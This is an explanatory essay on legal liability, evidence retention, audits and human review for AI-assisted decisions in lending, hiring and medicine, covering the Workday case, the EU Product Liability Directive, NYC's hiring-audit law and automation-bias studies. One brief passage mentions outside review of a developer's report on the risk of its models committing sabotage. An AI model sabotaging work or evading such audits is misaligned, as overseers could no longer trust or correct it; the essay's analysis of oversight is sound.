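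A company can therefore advertise an audit without the people affected ever learning the result. Workday's tests may show that its tools are fair, but nobody outside the company can tell. The privilege has a respectable purpose, since companies will look harder for problems if opponents can't use the findings against them. But it also lets a company test first, then waive the privilege and rely on the results only if they are good.

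In light of the ruling, Houston Harbaugh advises other vendors to run tests for legal advice separately from tests for regulators, because routine compliance work is much harder to shield from disclosure. A legally required audit is therefore more likely to reach a claimant than a voluntary one. For this reason, Colorado's repealed impact assessments might have been useful to applicants, even though only the attorney general could enforce them under the 2024 Act.

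### Evidence that belongs to someone else

Whether a vendor is liable to someone outside a contract doesn't depend on that contract, but who had to hand over the applicant data depended largely on Workday's standard agreement. In American lawsuits, a party must produce only what it possesses or controls. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) quotes the agreement, under which the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content. The agreement let Workday disclose a customer's data if a court ordered it to, but gave it no right to obtain the data whenever it wished, so Beeler held that Workday did not control the data.

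The plaintiffs can demand the data from each employer instead. Workday has more than 11,500 customers, and some employers that received such demands told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate. The loan applicant could be sent back and forth in the same way. The software firm might hold her bank statements on its servers under a contract that makes them the lender's property, while the lender says it has no access to the prompt that contained them.

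On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Members of the age group must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by one of Workday's AI features, and Workday says "there is no evidence" that the overwhelming majority were. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained doesn't include anyone's age.

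Part of this argument is fair. Each customer chooses whether to turn the features on, and someone whom no tool scored has no claim about scoring. Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applicants for most jobs get one or the other, and it doesn't show whether older people got them more often.

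The rest of the argument depends on records that the plaintiffs don't have. With a log of which tool scored which application, they could identify the group's members almost mechanically. The missing records help Workday, which built the tools. Bot Mutiny stresses that the filings contain Workday's arguments and no findings by the court. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

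### Europe's rule for defective software

European courts will soon be able to respond more strongly to defendants that withhold evidence. The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Some guides give a date one day later because the EU corrected the text in May. The directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly counts software as a product. Its preamble adds that this includes software supplied over the internet, and that AI providers count as manufacturers.

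Suppose a hospital buys a tool in which an LLM summarises patients' records. The summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, a doctor prescribes penicillin and the patient nearly dies. She has to prove that the tool was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Her claim against the tool's maker could then go like this:

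1. She presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as her medical record and the summary.
2. The court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which should prevent it from dumping a million log entries on her.
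3. If the maker fails to disclose, the court presumes that the tool was defective. It does the same if she shows that the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned.
4. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is of a typical kind.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

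The maker can rebut each presumption with evidence. It can't rely on a contract that excludes its liability to her, and the doctor's carelessness would not reduce what it owes her. The LLM's provider may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component, unless it proves that the fault lay in the tool's design or in instructions from the tool's maker. The two companies would argue over whether the model or the system prompt left out the allergy, and they could hardly settle this without a record of both.

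The presumptions may prove narrower in practice. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) points out that the directive leaves open what counts as a failure to disclose. A maker that deleted its logs a year earlier could say they were no longer at its disposal. If the hospital holds the only copy, the patient would need national law to get it, because a hospital that merely uses the tool is not its manufacturer. Legal privilege is another uncertainty. Baird (2026), a contributor to a blog on drug and device litigation, mentions that the new disclosure duties pose risks to privileged communications, which could include bias tests like Workday's.

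Michot and Kristensen also write that breaking the EU AI Act's safety requirements leads to a presumption of defect. That is right in principle, but the Act's high-risk duties for medical devices don't start until August 2028. Even then, the patient would have to persuade a court that the rule was meant to prevent her kind of injury. This would be easy for a rule on accuracy but harder for the rule on logging, because a log entry would not have stopped the doctor.

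### Which countries are ready, and which losses count

A directive takes effect through national laws, and in general a patient can't rely on it against a private company until her country has passed such a law. Covington (2025), a law firm's overview updated in August 2026, lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted their laws. Eight other countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, had published bills. In September, Baird still counted three finished laws, with drafts in twelve more countries. Less than four months before the deadline, the other twelve of the 27 member states had no draft. Products already on the market stay under the old directive of 1985, which didn't mention software.

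None of this helps the loan applicant, because the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. Under its preamble, "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination" don't trigger liability by themselves. Pure economic loss is money lost without any injury or damage, such as the losses from a wrongly refused loan or an AI agent's bad payment. The directive does cover medically recognised psychological harm, so an applicant whom the refusal made clinically depressed might try to use it. She would still have to show that the product was unsafe, and "unsafe" doesn't describe a bad credit assessment well.

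A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped her by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume causation in ordinary fault-based claims. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were split over reviving such rules.

### Deleting the file before the lawsuit

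Evidence also has to survive until someone asks for it. This table sets the retention periods described earlier beside the time people have to bring a claim:

| Case | How long the organisation must keep records | How long the person has | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal, US federal law | 25 months after the notice | 5 years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Nearly 3 years |
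| Loan refusal in Colorado | 3 years under SB 26-189 | The same 5 years; SB 26-189 gives her no right to sue | 2 years |
| Job rejection in California | 4 years | 3 years to complain to the state, then 1 year to sue after its notice | Small |
| Injury from AI software in the EU | At least 6 months for a high-risk system's logs, once the duty applies | 3 years from learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable; usually no later than 10 years after the product's launch | Several years |

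Suppose an American lender refuses the applicant on 14 March 2027. Regulation B lets it delete her file from mid-April 2029, and it does. In 2030 a newspaper reveals that the loan product mislabelled thousands of transfers. She can sue until March 2032, but the lender no longer has the memo. She still has the refusal letter and her own bank statements, which would show that the gambling claim was false, but not whether the error came from the LLM, the prompt or a missing page, or whether the lender treated other groups of customers better.

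The European gap is harder to predict, because the three years start only when the injured person knows, or should know, about the defect. If the patient learned after two years that the tool had dropped other people's allergies too, her time to sue would just have begun, but the hospital could have deleted the log of her own summary eighteen months earlier. The AI Act's technical documentation must be kept for ten years, but it describes the product, not what the LLM read on the day of her treatment.

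Under Regulation B, a lender that has notice of a lawsuit or an official investigation must keep the applicant's records until the matter ends. American courts go further and expect a company to preserve evidence once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. However, a federal court can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. Routine deletion on a published schedule, before anyone complains, will usually be safe. Someone who suspects a mistake should therefore write to the lender early and ask it to keep the file.

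### Do detailed logs create liability?

Companies have reason to hesitate before keeping detailed logs. If the lender records that its officers accept the LLM's memos after an average of 21 seconds, a lawyer who obtains the log can start building a case on behalf of every refused applicant. Without the log, the lawyer has only a letter and one angry client. Axon defends its handling of police drafts on similar grounds. European companies fear the new presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, wants official guidance on them. It also reports that participants at the forum's March 2026 meeting warned that uneven national laws would bring more litigation.

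Companies now face legal risks if they fail to keep records. CDF Labor Law, which advises employers, warns that if a company doesn't keep data on how its hiring affects different groups, a plaintiff or an agency may be able to infer that the effect was unfair. It recommends keeping the related data as well as the application forms. In Europe, a maker that can't produce a log may be unable to rebut the presumption that its product was defective. A lender without the memo can't prove that the reasons in its letter were the real ones.

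Good records can also protect the innocent party. If Workday is right that its tools never scored most of the 15,000 people in the age group, it could prove this with a complete log, which would be more convincing than complaining that the plaintiffs lack evidence. In the loan case, a record of the prompt could clear the software firm by showing that the lender added the sentence about gambling.

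But these incentives are strongest where software injures someone in Europe or where an American employer has a specific duty to keep data, and much weaker where a lender refuses a loan. No European presumption covers the applicant's loss, and an American lender takes little legal risk if it keeps the minimum records for 25 months and then deletes them. A lender that wanted only to limit lawsuits might reasonably do that, so fear of liability is unlikely to produce better records of loan decisions until lenders must keep them for as long as applicants can sue.

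## Do audits and human review catch errors?

Even if a lender kept a perfect record of the refusal for as long as the applicant could sue, the false gambling debt would stand until someone, such as an auditor or the loan officer, opened the file and noticed it. The evidence on how well either catches errors is mostly discouraging. New York City requires audits of hiring software, but researchers have found few published audits, and the city has done little to enforce the law. In one experiment, most doctors failed to correct the errors in AI-drafted replies to patients.

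### Who audits, and what they can see

Four kinds of auditor could examine the loan product:

| Auditor | What they can usually see | Why an error might survive |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's own staff | Applicants' files, logs and approvals | The lender decides whether to act on the findings |
| An auditor the lender pays | Whatever the contract allows | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | It may lack time or technical staff |
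| An independent researcher | Public documents, and the product's replies if outsiders can use it | Real applicants' files are out of reach |

The usual terms for levels of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which took three of them from software testing and added a fourth. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and read the outputs, for instance by submitting invented bank statements and reading the resulting memo. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the LLM gave to "gambling" and "personal". With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights, and retrain it to look for hidden abilities. Outside-the-box access, the added term, covers information about how people built and used the system, such as code, training data, documentation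 and the developer's own test results.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits, in which auditors see only a model's final outputs, miss too much. Auditors can't try every input or examine the model separately from its filters. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. The researchers suggest protecting trade secrets by letting auditors run any test they like on a model without being able to copy it.

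For a single loan refusal, outside-the-box access would matter most. If one page of the bank statements never reached the LLM, an auditor could discover that from the lender's log but not from the LLM's weights. The lender may not have the weights anyway, because a business that rents a commercial LLM over the internet has little more than black-box access itself. However, Ojewale and colleagues note that external auditors typically have a limited view of a company's internal processes and logs.

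### Audits of the companies that make LLMs

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed outside assessments of the leading AI developers as of December 2025. Most assessors had the same access as ordinary users. Participation was voluntary, and only a few developers took part, usually under confidential contracts. Assessors depended on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated the system without having it reassessed.

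The paper proposes four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, such as the research organisation METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Level 2 would give auditors more confidential information and make them rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

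Brundage and colleagues also want standards for the auditors. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, use standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. An accreditation scheme would certify them, and a separate body, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, could revoke their accreditation. They cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings that audits can fail when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

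Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from these proposals. But their account of current practice is more believable because it doesn't flatter their own field. They also recommend that an audit's findings lapse once the facts behind them change. For the lender, a good result for version 13 of the system prompt would no longer count after the software firm introduced version 14.

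### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied audit mandate. It covers hiring software whether or not it contains an LLM. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, since July 2023 employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, the results are public and candidates have been told about the tool. The auditor must be independent of the employer.

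The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, subject to other discrimination law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also largely let the auditor decide how to access the software and what evidence to collect.

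For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with open jobs in the city. Most of the sample came from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it doesn't represent the whole job market.

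These figures don't mean that 95 per cent of the employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies to an employer that gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight and a CV review and an interview 30 per cent each. A second employer could use the same software but give the score 30 per cent and the other two 35 per cent each, and the law wouldn't apply unless the score was used to overrule other conclusions.

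Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and a job applicant has no formal way to challenge that decision. A missing report may also mean that the employer uses no such software, is still waiting for an auditor, or has put the report where nobody can find it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a missing report breaks the law, which is the situation that *Null Compliance* is named after. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another company published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

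An employer may also have a financial reason to hide an audit. At the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, one continuing violation costs $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a bad impact ratio could cost far more. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. *Null Compliance* had found only nine such ratios out of 386. The two results are compatible because an audit contains many ratios, and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count towards the 53 per cent.

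In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom k were selected, and x further applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

k / (n + x) and (k + x) / (n + x)

at the extremes, where all the unknown applicants belong to that group. In the example above, suppose that the sex of 50 more applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women whom the software rejected, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the software had selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. Under this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The figure drops to 28 per cent if the unknown applicants are distributed like the known ones, which is more realistic.

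Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The law allows auditors to use test data when there isn't enough historical data, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. In some cases, the auditor created applicants' scores with a random number generator. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the report. Two of the paper's authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, but the team has released its data and code for others to check.

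### Who checked the checkers?

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law over the law's first two years. The city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comparison leaves out employers that published no audit.

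The department relied on complaints, which rarely reached it. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75 per cent were misrouted. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even a working helpline would be of limited use, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know an employer has used.

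According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, the department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints or to investigate fully the ones the comptroller had found. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, since a department that doesn't look for violations will have little evidence of them. *Null Compliance* had reported that the department lacked the power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the law allows it.

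New York City's oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use. A city spokesman said this year's list was the longest so far.

### How often doctors catch an LLM's errors

If outside audits are rare, human reviewers matter more. The laws described earlier require or encourage human oversight, and the main threat to it is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms of this bias. People may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them to.

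Medicine has the most relevant experiments. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* explains that four of the drafts contained errors. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix it properly, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reported that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error, yet 75 per cent of the group considered the drafts safe.

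Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3 per cent on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the doctors who saw error-free recommendations.

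The averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. But both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the wrong advice made doctors worse than they would have been alone or only deprived them of correct help. The doctors had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, while the loan officer accepted the memo after 21 seconds.

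*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and no LLM was involved. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, much as a fairly reliable product would.

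Human review sometimes works well. *For the record* summarises research in which it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Two likely reasons are that a misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense and that doctors checking their own notes remember the appointment. The loan officer had no memory of the transfer to compare with the memo, so he could find the error only by opening the statements or asking the applicant. Even doctors have trouble with omissions, because they must notice something that isn't on the page.

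The amount of editing is a poor measure of how well people check, because an unchanged draft may be correct. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors left 143 of 960 AI-drafted notes unchanged, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 per cent for one doctor to 69.3 per cent for another. A hospital could use such figures to decide whose notes to inspect, but someone would still have to compare those notes with recordings of the appointments.

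### Helping reviewers notice

Asking the software to explain its advice is an unreliable way to help reviewers catch errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. This suggests that making verification easier could help, for instance by displaying the line from the bank statement beside the words "gambling debt".

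Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning system on 72 doctors trained in AI. All of them diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating from three LLMs of different families, with a green, amber or red light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

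This is a useful gain, though its size is uncertain and the trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. A lender could have three other LLMs label the transfer and show the officer a red light when they disagree. But if all three made the same mistake, the light would be green and the officer would have even less reason to check.

The lender could also test its officers by slipping memos with known errors into their work. If they caught 6 of 20, the lender would have an estimate of how often they catch errors, which it can't get from its log of clicks. It would have to remove the false memos before they affected a customer.

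### A warning without a repair

Errors also have to be dealt with once they are caught. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) tested a chain of three LLM stages. The first made a decision, the second audited the evidence behind it and the third handled problem cases. The test used 60 cases based on complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, each run with intact evidence and with three kinds of damage: lost detail, missing items and conflicting information.

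Among valid outputs, meaning those in the required format, all 141 audit reports on damaged cases flagged the damage, but the final stage recovered none of its 112 cases. Damaged evidence also tended to produce more valid outputs. In the decision stage, 51 per cent of outputs were valid with intact evidence and 85 per cent when detail had been lost, so a company that monitored only formatting errors would have thought its system was improving.

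The "audit" here was a step in a computer program, with no human or outside auditor, and the verdicts on whether errors were detected and recovered came from the model's own outputs. Rahman tested one model, GLM-5.2, in one set-up. He doesn't rule out that a different design, such as one with human review or document retrieval, would recover some cases. It probably would, since a stage that receives only a damaged file can hardly restore a missing page. In the loan case, an alert about the seventh page would help only if somebody fetched the page and reconsidered the application.

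### What checking costs

Automated checks are cheap. Rahman's 720 planned calls to the LLM cost an estimated $2.27 at most. Human review is more expensive because it takes people's time. In a simulation cited by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, which would add up to an hour and a half a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. Audits take outsiders' time too. Gerchick's team spent hundreds of hours finding and processing audits that a public register could have put in one place.

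When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it forecast that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It also forecast that human oversight would cost an organisation using such a system €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

The oversight figure of €8,000 looks low for a busy lender. At €40 an hour, it pays for 200 hours of review. If comparing a memo with the bank statements takes five minutes, that covers 2,400 applications a year. A lender with 50,000 applications would need about twenty times the budget, or would have to limit full checks to refusals and a random sample of approvals.

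### Paperwork or weak enforcement?

Plenty of evidence from New York supports critics of audit mandates. Employers there posted reports based on random numbers. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although demographic data was missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. Brundage and colleagues favour audits but also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". If that happens, an employer can show a worried applicant a certificate without having changed anything.

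Defenders reply that New York tested a weak version of auditing. The findings on the 32 companies support them, because the comptroller's staff found many more problems than the city had in the same companies. *Null Compliance* also cites good evidence from outside AI, a study by Duflo and colleagues of factory pollution in India, where auditors paid by the factories often reported false readings. The experiment instead assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and made them subject to rechecks. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

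Better enforcement alone would not make Local Law 144 effective, because the law doesn't require anyone to fix what an audit finds. Defenders of audits are right about incentives, but they can't attribute every disappointing result to weak enforcement. If they did, no evidence could count against audits.

An audit of the loan product would be more than a formality if the auditor chose the files, compared them with the original bank statements and could make the lender act on the result. Suppose 2 per cent of refusals result from a mislabelled transfer. An auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen refusals and recognises every error has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one, and reading 300 raises that to more than 99 per cent. The applicant's own file would probably not be in the sample, so she would benefit only if the lender had to search its other refusals for the same mistake and reopen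 the affected cases.
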